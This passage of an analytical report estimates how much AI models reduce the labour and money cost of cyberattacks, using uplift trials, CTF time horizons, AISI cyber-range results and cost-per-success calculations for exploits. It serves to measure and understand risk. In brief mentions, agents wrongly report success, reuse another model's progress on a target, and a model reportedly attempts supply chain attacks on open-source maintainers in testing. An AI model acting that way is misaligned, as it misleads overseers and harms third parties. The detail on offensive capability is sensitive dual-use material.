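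With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a range from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Researchers usually calculate sample size from a guess about the baseline success rate, so a trial that looked large enough can prove too small if the task is too hard. RAND's harder attack chains had the same problem.

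Recording intermediate progress can provide some information that counting completed tasks misses. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. This is better evidence of some benefit than the nine completions, though the 22 comparisons aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Across all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

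Hong and colleagues also took more care with the control group than most trials do. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Hong and colleagues gave participants their own laptops and blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had occasionally used AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to a group. Without that training, the trial would partly have measured how well people already knew the tools.

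Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger effect with AI models of about the same age. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a range from 2.63 to 6.87. But these novices answered questions and did programming tasks at a computer, whereas Hong and colleagues tested whether people could produce a physical result. A novice may get a correct answer from a chatbot and still be unable to put it into practice. A cybersecurity trial that tests whether people can name the right technique could likewise overstate the saving on a real attack.

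The trial by Zhang and colleagues was also less tightly controlled. Ten participants alternated between using AI and working without it, while another 47 worked under only one condition. The researchers also couldn't rule out that some of the control group used AI on other platforms.

However, one result suggests that trials with people can underestimate what AI makes possible. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them, so an attacker might do better by handing the whole task to a model.

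### The RAND challenges with agents

RAND tested this on its own attack chains and published the results on 25 June 2026, four weeks after the trial's results. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the challenges to two newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, through Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets its models run commands as agents. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and running the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers gave instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only slightly, when a process had stopped responding.

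In the trial, almost nobody had finished the harder chains after eight hours. A typical participant would therefore have needed longer, if they could have finished at all, so R for elapsed time is above 8. The trial was too short to establish how far above. R for labour could be much higher, because a person has to do little more than start the agent and check on it.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges in under an hour. That is plausible, given how simple their instructions were, but no novices took part in the re-test. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, and they could recognise when an agent was stuck. A beginner might stop too early or believe an agent that wrongly reported success.

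In at least one run, a model also saved time and money by finding and using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Real attackers might benefit in this way too, but a fair comparison with the human participants requires a fresh copy of the target for every run. The practice systems also had no defenders to notice an attack and respond. The human participants didn't face defenders either, so the comparison is still fair in this respect, but an agent might lose much of its speed if it had to avoid detection.

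In 2025, novices with a chatbot mostly failed the harder chains, and that result is still the best evidence of what those chatbots did for them. But after the re-test, the trial no longer supports the claim that AI gives beginners little help with difficult attacks. A reader who saw only the May results could have concluded that the people RAND tested were far from completing these attacks, when models already on sale could complete them.

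The models in the re-test were newer than those in the trial, and they could act without a person carrying out each step. To separate the effects of these two changes, researchers could run the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges, or give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

### Where people hold the AI back

In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed 41 people who used an AI assistant during a 24-hour student competition with 17 newly written challenges. They also ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and running its model cost $96.32.

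Tang and colleagues analyzed 2,299 chat messages and concluded that poor instructions and missing context held teams back more than limits in the models' reasoning did. Skilled participants gave the assistant more technical detail, while less skilled ones often repeated a request in the hope of a better answer. An agent avoids much of this difficulty because it writes its own instructions and sees the result of each command. Some participants named refusals as their biggest frustration, but the agents didn't run into them.

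The model also mattered, since all the agent designs did about equally badly with weaker models. RAND's later result may therefore have required both the newer models and the move to agents. This evidence is only suggestive, because Tang and colleagues didn't assign people to work with or without AI, and participants could choose from a range of models that may have been weaker than the best agent's.

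An earlier agent saved much less human time. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) report how one of them, a computer science student who had never tried hacking, attempted five challenges from an Austrian competition. The agent framework ran mostly on Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. The student solved four of the five, and the researchers compared the times with those that earlier competitors reported in a survey:

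| Challenge | Novice with an agent | Average reported by competitors |
|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 7.0 hours | 1.78 hours |
| Cyber-Gateway | 1.0 hour | 0.83 hours |
| Nokia | 1.0 hour | 2.29 hours |
| KDF_Dream | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.25 hours |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | 4.0 hours | 7.67 hours |

On CorpoFeed, the agent couldn't operate a standard debugging tool, so the student had to do part of the work by hand. A single failure like this can cancel out the time the agent saves on the rest of the task.

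In the last row, the student appears to have saved almost half the time, but at least one very long time had pulled up the respondents' average, and the student ranked only in the middle of them. The 3.25 hours for KDF_Dream appears to cover all four people who gave a time, although only one of them had solved it. None of these comparisons gives an R for AI, because many of the competitors were more experienced than the student, some of them used AI themselves, and nobody knows how the student would have done without it. The case shows that a beginner with an agent could solve real competition challenges before the 2026 models came out, though this beginner had about six years of experience running and engineering computer systems.

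Larger competitions include many more people working with agents, but the teams decide whether to use AI. In NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on the training platform Hack The Box, 120 teams used AI agents under human oversight and 958 teams worked without AI. Teams that knew how to set up agents may also have been better at security, so the comparison is not fully controlled, although Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes it as perhaps the largest controlled dataset of its kind.

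SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that NeuroGrid teams with AI completed about 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, while less skilled teams had weaker results. In RAND's trial, by contrast, novices apparently gained more than skilled participants. Neither result settles who benefits most. RAND had too few participants to compare skill levels, and NeuroGrid teams chose whether to use AI, so its effect can't be separated from differences between the teams.

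Both results could also be right, because RAND's novices asked a chatbot for advice, whereas a NeuroGrid team had to direct an agent. In a later Hack The Box competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had accounts for AI agents. The organiser itself warns in *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* that this doesn't prove the agents made those teams stronger.

### How trial results age

The newest models in RAND's trial were about nine months old when RAND published it. Part of the delay is hard to avoid, because researchers have to recruit and supervise participants and then analyse the results. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model in a day, but people who have already solved a challenge can't attempt it again as beginners.

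Models can also change during a trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a cybersecurity study had begun to refuse more requests, though its name hadn't changed. If this happens halfway through, early and late participants are using different products. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to fix the model version in advance. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as companies released them. This is closer to how people use AI, but the result doesn't describe any single model.

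Users' skill with AI also changes. Another researcher in the interviews expected complete beginners to gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of practice. A trial measures what people can do with a model now, but a developer deciding whether to release it also needs to know what they will be able to do after learning to use it. Training participants beforehand, or recruiting experienced AI users, would help researchers estimate this.

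The results of the group without AI go out of date much more slowly, because people's unaided skills change little in a year. Researchers can therefore compare each new agent with the same human results, if the challenges stay private and out of the models' training data. RAND's re-test did this for less than $20 in model charges. If some participants had been professionals with several days to finish, the comparison could have shown how many hours of skilled work the agent replaced. With the eight-hour limit, the results show only that most people needed longer.

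## What does a capture-the-flag score say about the hours an attacker saves?

Capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions have already produced human times for many hacking challenges, so researchers can test a model on the same challenges without timing people again. The score is the share of challenges the model solved, which can differ a lot from the share of the work it did. Suppose a test has eight challenges that take a professional one hour each and two that take 20 hours each. A model that solves only the eight short ones scores 80%, although it has done 8 of the 48 hours of work, or 17%. To convert a score into hours, researchers need a human time for every challenge.

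Such times often come from *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), one of the two benchmarks that SaferAI used to describe AI's abilities to its experts. It collects 40 challenges from four competitions and gives each a first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the best agents of 2024 solved no challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes. This does not mean that those agents could save an attacker at most 11 minutes per task.

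### What a first solve time measures

The more teams enter a competition, the further the fastest team's time tends to fall below the typical time. Suppose the median team needs six hours for a challenge and about two thirds of teams need between three and twelve. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the fastest of 100 teams will finish in about an hour and the fastest of 1,000 in about 40 minutes, even though the challenge is equally hard. An attacker of ordinary skill would need about six hours, so using the fastest team's one hour as the baseline makes the saving from AI look much too small.

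Other features of the figure can push it in the opposite direction. The clock starts when the organisers release a challenge, so if every strong team spends its first three hours on something else, those hours count too. The figure also doesn't account for team size. If a team of five finishes two hours after the release, the labour could be ten person-hours, or half an hour by one member while the others worked on different challenges.

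A challenge can also take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. One may take ten hours because it needs an idea that few people have, and another because somebody has to read thousands of lines of machine code. The difference doesn't matter for counting labour, since tedious hours cost an attacker as much as any others, but it does when researchers use time to measure difficulty. Tedium doesn't slow a model down, so a model may solve the tedious challenge easily and still fail at the one that needs an idea.

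First solve times are therefore more useful for ranking challenges than for estimating person-hours.

### How researchers calculate a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To calculate it, researchers run the model on many tasks with known human times and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time:

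ln(P / (1 − P)) = b × (ln h − ln t)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, P is the model's chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and P is 50%. The same formula can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Researchers choose the values of h and b that make the observed results most likely. By using the logarithm, they assume that going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten to twenty.

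Two models with the same 50% horizon can differ greatly in reliability. If h is 10 hours, a model with b = 1 succeeds 80% of the time on 2.5-hour tasks, while a model with b = 0.5 succeeds that often only on tasks of about 38 minutes or less.

### What a ten-hour horizon saves

Take the model with a 10-hour horizon and b = 1. Suppose a person spends one hour setting it up and checking its result on each task, and does the whole task by hand if it fails. The expected labour is then 1 + (1 − P) × t:

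| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success | Expected labour with AI | Hours saved | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 91% | 1.1 hours | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 hours | 80% | 1.5 hours | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 hours | 67% | 2.7 hours | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 10 hours | 50% | 6.0 hours | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| 40 hours | 20% | 33.0 hours | 7.0 | 1.2 |

The model saves four hours on a 10-hour task, but on a one-hour task, using it adds slightly more time than it saves. Doubling the horizon to 20 hours raises R on the 10-hour task from 1.7 to 2.3, so it doesn't halve the cost.

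These figures are based on one attempt per task. Running the model again takes little human time, especially in a CTF challenge, where finding the hidden string proves success. If each attempt at a 10-hour task had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94% of the time, and R would rise to about 6. But a 50% success rate can also mean that the model always solves half of the 10-hour tasks and never solves the other half, in which case more attempts would not help. The fitted curve is the same in both cases, so estimating labour also requires the results of repeated attempts at each task.

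When an agent fails, the person who takes over also may not have to start from scratch. If the agent left good notes, the person might need three hours instead of ten, which would raise R for a single attempt from 1.7 to 4. But the person might instead spend two hours finding out that the agent's reported success was false.

### AISI's horizons for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates horizons at an 80% success rate, using self-contained tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. It gives each model at most 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions.

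In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, considerably exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

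The human times are less reliable than the doubling time might suggest. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would not change. If the estimates were too long only for the hardest tasks, recent models would look better than they are and the doubling time would be too short.

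Evidence from outside the security field partly supports the doubling time. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over roughly the same period. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gave about 3.6 months. The 50% horizon on METR's tasks, which were mostly software tasks, was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

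These results are for general software work, so the 27-hour figure doesn't measure the length of an attack that AI can carry out. It's also a 50% horizon, so it isn't comparable with AISI's 80% horizons. If b were 1, a 27-hour horizon at 50% would be less than seven hours at 80%.

### Google DeepMind's cost differential score

Rodriguez and colleagues proposed using test results to estimate cost more directly. An evaluator would find the bottlenecks in typical attacks and test a model on tasks from each. The evaluator would compare the model's working time with that of people or ordinary tools, and record how often it succeeded, how much skill its user needed, and whether it could repeat the task on many targets. The evaluator would then use these measurements to produce a "cost differential score", which would be higher for a model that could do more to change the economics of attacks.

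The only results the paper reports are solve rates. It gives no numerical score and no formula for combining the measurements. Its heatmap shows possible cost reductions for each type of attack and each stage, but the cells contain no figures.

In that 2025 test, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests for AI. The model could issue at most 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11:

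| Difficulty | Solved | Assumed hours per challenge | Hours solved, of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawman (checks that the model can follow instructions) | 2 of 2 | 0.5 | 1 of 1 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 | 1 | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 | 4 | 16 of 112 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 | 16 | 16 of 192 |
| All | 11 of 50 | | 37 of 313 |

The paper gives no hours, so these are invented. With them, a model that scores 22% does 12% of the work. Even if the model cost nothing to run and nobody had to check its answers, R for the whole set would be only 1.13. Different assumptions would give a different R, so a cost score can't be calculated from solve rates alone.

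The model did best at operational security tasks, such as avoiding detection, where it succeeded 40% of the time. Its success rate was 30% in malware development, 11% in reconnaissance and 6% in exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it may have done well at operational security because those tasks depend less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. In that case, the 40% partly reflects how the challenges were built and doesn't mean that the model cuts the cost of staying hidden by 40%.

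Newer results from the same company, now called Irregular, have a very different pattern, although the scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025 because the categories and challenges may differ. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on individual challenges in both network attacks and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it averaged only 52%, barely above Sol's 51%. If evasion takes a large share of an attack's labour, an average over all the challenges would overstate the saving.

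### The parts of an attack with no flag

The organizers of a CTF challenge have already done work that an attacker would normally have to do. They have chosen the target, connected it to the player's computer and made sure it contains a flaw. A real attacker may examine fifty companies before finding one worth the effort, and may spend weeks on software that turns out to have no usable flaw. Real attackers also need servers and accounts that investigators can't trace back to them.

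The challenge also ends once the player has the hidden string, whereas a ransomware gang with access to a network still has to find the valuable data, negotiate with the victim and launder the payment. If only 30% of an attack's labour resembles CTF work, and AI speeds up only that part, R can't exceed about 1.4.

CTF scores may also understate the time an attacker saves. Sanabria (2026) points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most CTF challenges, because criminals want easy money. Many still get in through flaws that are years old. A model that fails the hard challenges might therefore save a criminal a lot of time on ordinary work, such as writing convincing emails or copying a website.

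So better scores on the hardest challenges may also leave most criminals' costs unchanged. If a gang already gets into enough companies through old flaws, a cheaper way to find new ones saves it nothing. A spy agency whose targets have installed every update would benefit much more.

### Multi-step attacks on cyber ranges

Cyber ranges are the strongest reply to the complaint that CTF challenges are isolated puzzles. They are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. Experts build AISI's ranges from machines, services and weaknesses arranged in sequence. A model has to find its own route through the network, keep track of what it has discovered and use the results of one step in the next.

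"The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small company network with weak defences. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version of that model also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower". Since then, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) has reported results on a harder network, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route:

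| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model must be very reliable at each step to complete a long attack. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, and a failure at any of them ended the run, a model would need a 98.4% chance of success at each step to finish six runs in ten, and 96.3% to finish three in ten. Real runs are easier to finish because an agent can retry a step, but the calculation shows that a small improvement in reliability can double the completion rate. The jump from no successes to 11 out of 11 on Zero Energy may therefore reflect a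 smaller improvement in the underlying skills than it suggests.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models on Zero Energy formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. This behaviour weakens the argument that high scores come only from recognising familiar puzzles.

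The range gives a good measure of elapsed time with AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). No person had to help during the attack, so the only human labour was starting the agent and reading its results.

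Calculating R would also require the time that skilled people need to reach the same goal on the same network. Constantin mentions that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, but that figure isn't comparable to the five hours, because building a network is a different job from breaking into it. A skilled team might need days or months to break in.

AISI disabled the models' safeguards for these tests, so the results also don't show what a member of the public could do. Models that anyone can download are a better guide to what most attackers can use. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that these trail the leading closed models by about seven months on AISI's ranges. On The Last Ones, the downloadable GLM-5.2 does about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. The gap on single tasks is only around four months, so a CTF score may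 overstate how well downloadable models can carry out a whole attack. AISI treats the seven-month gap as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also can't tell whether a model that fails on a range lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan.

### When somebody is defending the network

Zero Energy has more realistic defences than the earlier ranges, including software that automatically detects and blocks suspicious activity on each machine. It has no security team, and neither people nor AI investigate alarms or throw the attacker out. Zorz lists several other differences from a real company:

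- AISI turned off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly inside the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The attacker had the narrow goal of recovering one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, and didn't have to steal data or disrupt anything.
- A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

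Each of these probably made the task easier, but other simplifications could have made it harder. The network had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which attackers often rely on in real companies. It also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a person steering the agent might have improved its results.

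A security team can greatly reduce an attack's chance of success. If a model can perform all 32 steps of an attack perfectly, but defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and ending the attack at each step, the model will finish only 19% of the time. If that chance is 1%, it will finish 72% of the time.

However, defenders don't change R if human attackers and the AI run the same risk of detection at each step, because the expected cost per success then rises by the same factor with and without AI. R falls if the AI is easier to detect. With a 2% risk per step for people and 5% for the AI, people finish 52% of their attacks and the AI finishes 19%, so a test without defenders would overstate R by a factor of 2.7. Estimating the saving therefore requires detection rates for both, measured on the same network.

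The available tests don't provide such a comparison. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. This seems to contradict AISI's result for the same model on a "hardened" network, though the two organisations may use the word for different levels of protection. The model also scored 52% on evasion challenges, which is a reason to expect it to have more trouble on a network that somebody is monitoring, but a score on separate challenges can't be converted into a detection rate per step.

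AISI has also tested models on a system with real defences, a test copy of its own research platform. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes and found several, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. This is evidence that AI can find weaknesses that a defended system's owners have missed. But the owners were running the search themselves, so nobody was trying to stop it, and an attacker would also have to exploit the weakness without being noticed.

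"Defended" also describes very different organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised attacks by specialists from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. They gained high-level control of both organisations' networks, although one security team had detected and contained the initial intrusion. The other detected nothing. A range without active defenders may be fairly realistic for an attack on the organisation that detected nothing, but it leaves out much of the work of attacking the other.

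### Saturation, leaked solutions and under-elicited models

Many of the tests have become too easy for the best models. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. When a model solves every task, researchers have no failures on long tasks from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 80% or 50%. They can then put only a lower bound on the model's horizon, and treating that bound as the true value understates what AI can do.

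AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit partly because, without it, success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated. The limit allows fair comparisons between models, but it also makes the horizons too low. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so the limit would have stopped it after about 3% of those tokens. Newer models also benefit more from extra tokens, so the limit probably makes progress look slower than it is.

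Researchers call a test under-elicited when the model could have done better with more attempts, better tools or better instructions. DeepMind's test, which had a limit of 30 commands, is an example. The Decoder reports that AISI thinks its own tests may slightly understate what downloadable models can do, because nobody tuned the set-up for them. Under-elicited tests underestimate the saving a determined attacker could achieve. Attackers have a reason to keep improving a set-up that almost works, even past the point where a deadline would usually stop an evaluator.

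Leaked solutions have the opposite effect. Players often publish their solutions after a public competition, and a model may have been trained on them. It can then solve in minutes a challenge that took people a day, even though it would have struggled with a new one of the same difficulty. The measure of human time is accurate, but the result doesn't show that the model can save that time on a target nobody has written about.

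Researchers can check for this by rebuilding a test with newer material. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the software company noze, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version made from flaws published in the previous three months. Part of the gap may exist because the model had memorized some of the older flaws. The newer flaws may also be harder, since the aim was to make a test that the model couldn't completely solve. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give the new version to a model trained after those flaws became public, or time people on both versions.

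Private challenges such as DeepMind's reduce the risk of leaks, but outsiders can't check how hard they are. A model that has memorised how to exploit an old flaw still saves an attacker time against a company that hasn't installed the update, whether or not its score reflects an ability to find new flaws.

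## What does a successful attack by an AI agent cost in money?

An agent can work through a simulated network for hours without human help, as the models on the Zero Energy range did, but somebody pays for every token it reads or writes. That includes the tokens it spends on attempts that fail, so the expected cost per success (total spending over successes) depends on the success rate as well as the price of a run:

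expected cost per success = average cost per run / success rate

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting this figure alongside the success rate and gives a leading model's results on two challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
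| Moving between machines and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | About $965 |

Both costs are within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 amateur, so success rates this low don't necessarily mean that the model can't do the job.

Failed runs account for more than 99% of the $965 that a successful network attack costs, so counting only the successful run would understate the cost by a factor of 135. About 23 runs fail for every one that succeeds, and each failed run costs more because it usually continues to its limit, while a successful run stops when it reaches the goal.

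The limit on each run therefore affects the estimated cost per success. Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps per run on this challenge. If every successful run had finished before spending $10, an attacker could stop all runs at $10 and pay about $237 per success. AISI suggests calculating the cost at several budget limits to avoid overestimating it. *Beyond Success Rate* criticises security tests for usually measuring the best an agent can do on a generous budget. Such tests can show whether a model can do a task at all, but not the cheapest way to do it.

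The expected cost is also an average, so an unlucky attacker may have to spend more. Someone with exactly $224 to spend on the cryptography challenge has about a 64% chance of success, and would need about $670 for a 95% chance.

Irregular's rates may also come from very few successes. One success in 24 runs gives a rate of 4.16%, but is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 a run, the expected cost per success could then be as low as $190 or as high as $38,000.

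### When no run succeeds

With no successes, the formula divides by zero, but the failures still put a lower bound on the cost. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. After 100 failures,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

At $40 a run, the expected cost per success is therefore at least about $1,300, a third of the $4,000 already spent. The same fraction holds for any large number of runs n, because the upper bound on p is then roughly 3/n. Irregular points out that a task unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. If the money paid for many runs, the expected cost per success is at least about $3,300 in the first case and about 67 cents in the second.

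Tests on the hardest targets often involve few attempts. OpenAI reports in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the nine "Elite" challenges it tried in Irregular's test on real systems. If each challenge counts as one trial, nine failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 28% on challenges of this kind.

The bound also applies only to the set-up that produced the failures. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview searched for better attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used encryption method of its type. The first runs ended with the model reporting that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher then told it that models tend to give up too early on this problem, and it rewrote its own set-up to look for new ideas. It eventually found an attack 200 to 800 times faster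 than the best previous one. A lower bound calculated from the first runs would not have applied to the later ones.

### Many targets or just one

Expected cost per success suits an attacker who can retry freely or move on to another target. Suppose a run costs $40 and succeeds 5% of the time, and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting the defenders, who then close the way in. The chance of getting into a given target before that happens is

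0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 21%

The attacker spends an average of $167 per target. Attacking 100 similar targets costs about $16,700 and yields 21 successes, or $800 each, the same as $40 divided by 5%. Detection therefore doesn't change the cost per success for a criminal who doesn't care which companies they target, provided that new targets are free to find and alerted defenders don't warn the others.

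A spy agency that needs one particular target has a 79% chance of losing its route into that target, and paying for more runs doesn't help. Its chance of success within the first few attempts therefore matters more than the price. OpenAI measures this on one of its tests by averaging the results of single attempts, partly because defenders can look for attackers who try the same thing many times.

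### What the model bill leaves out

Someone has to build the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, before the first run. If that takes 20 days at $2,000 a day, it adds $4,000 to the cost of each successful attack if the attacker succeeds ten times, or $40 if the attacker succeeds a thousand times. Irregular notes that a skilled group may run agents more cheaply than its testers do, while an attacker who can't build an equally good harness will pay more.

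Somebody also has to check whether the flaws an agent reports are real. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet search 200 little-used Chrome extensions for flaws, at a total cost of $270. The model reported flaws in 54 extensions, and these were real in 19 and severe in three. The search therefore cost $5 for each extension with a reported flaw, $14 for each with a real flaw and $90 for each with a severe one. pwnkit's *Cost per Flag* (2026), a post by the maker of an AI testing tool, rejects cost per finding because a tool can improve its score by raising more false alarms, and counts only verified successes.

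Carlini and colleagues checked the 54 reports by hand. If each check took an hour at $100, the checking would have cost $5,400, or 20 times as much as running the model. Including it raises the cost of finding each severe flaw from $90 to $1,890. Some attackers could skip the checking by trying every reported flaw on real victims, but they would first need working exploits, which the 2025 model couldn't produce for them.

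Experts may also need to correct the agent's result. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, GPT-6 Astra took 29 hours to produce a browser exploit in one of OpenAI's tests. Investigators then found that the tested browser lacked some of the protections in the public release, and the model needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit. Counting only the first 29 hours would therefore understate the cost of an exploit that works on the public release.

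The bill for using the model doesn't cover untraceable servers or money laundering either. If a launderer keeps 30% of a $10,000 ransom, laundering alone costs the attacker $3,000, about three times the $965 in the network example.

### The $100,000 attack on HAWK

Anthropic's best-documented figure is for an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. Claude Mythos Preview found a way to halve the scheme's effective key strength. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model charges. The model worked with one researcher over a week, who had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in this type of cryptography. The researcher mostly managed the project while the agents did the mathematics.

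A week of that researcher's time at $2,000 a day would add only 10% to the bill. The attack was fairly easy to check because its code can be run. The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) reports that the code takes a few hours on a weakened version of HAWK that the scheme's designers provided as a challenge.

The AES attack also cost roughly $100,000 in model charges, but it is far too slow to test by running it, so people had to check the reasoning. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning the necessary cryptography, checking the result and writing the paper. At $2,000 per eight-hour day, 300 hours of this work would cost $75,000. Specialists would have needed less time, and an attacker wouldn't write a paper, but two results with about the same model bill can still have very different total costs.

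The cost of the HAWK attack without AI is hard to estimate. The $100,000 would pay for 50 days of expert work at the same rate. Cryptography Engineering points out that the attack extends well-known tools and contains no fundamentally new mathematics, so a specialist with the right idea might have needed less than 50 days. In that case, AI would have saved elapsed time but no money. On the other hand, HAWK had survived two years of expert review, though that review can't serve as a baseline because nobody has published how many hours the reviewers worked, and they didn't find this attack.

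The $100,000 is also the cost of a success that Anthropic chose to publish. If it had spent as much on each of four other schemes and found nothing, the cost per success would be $500,000. The figure can't be compared with the cost of breaking into a company, because the result is a weakness in HAWK, a scheme that nobody had deployed, and attacks on HAWK's larger keys remain impractical.

### Cheaper exploits, and what their prices cover

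Most published prices for exploits are much lower. *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283* (Paganini, 2026) itemizes the cost of a working Chrome exploit made mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which took 2.33 billion tokens over 1,765 requests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits* describes a test in which the researcher Sean Heelan asked GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 to exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript. The models produced more than 40 working exploits, and a standard attempt cost about $30. Forkast reports that a July 2026 study by the company Quantro Security found a median computing cost of $2.83 for a verified demonstration of a flaw.

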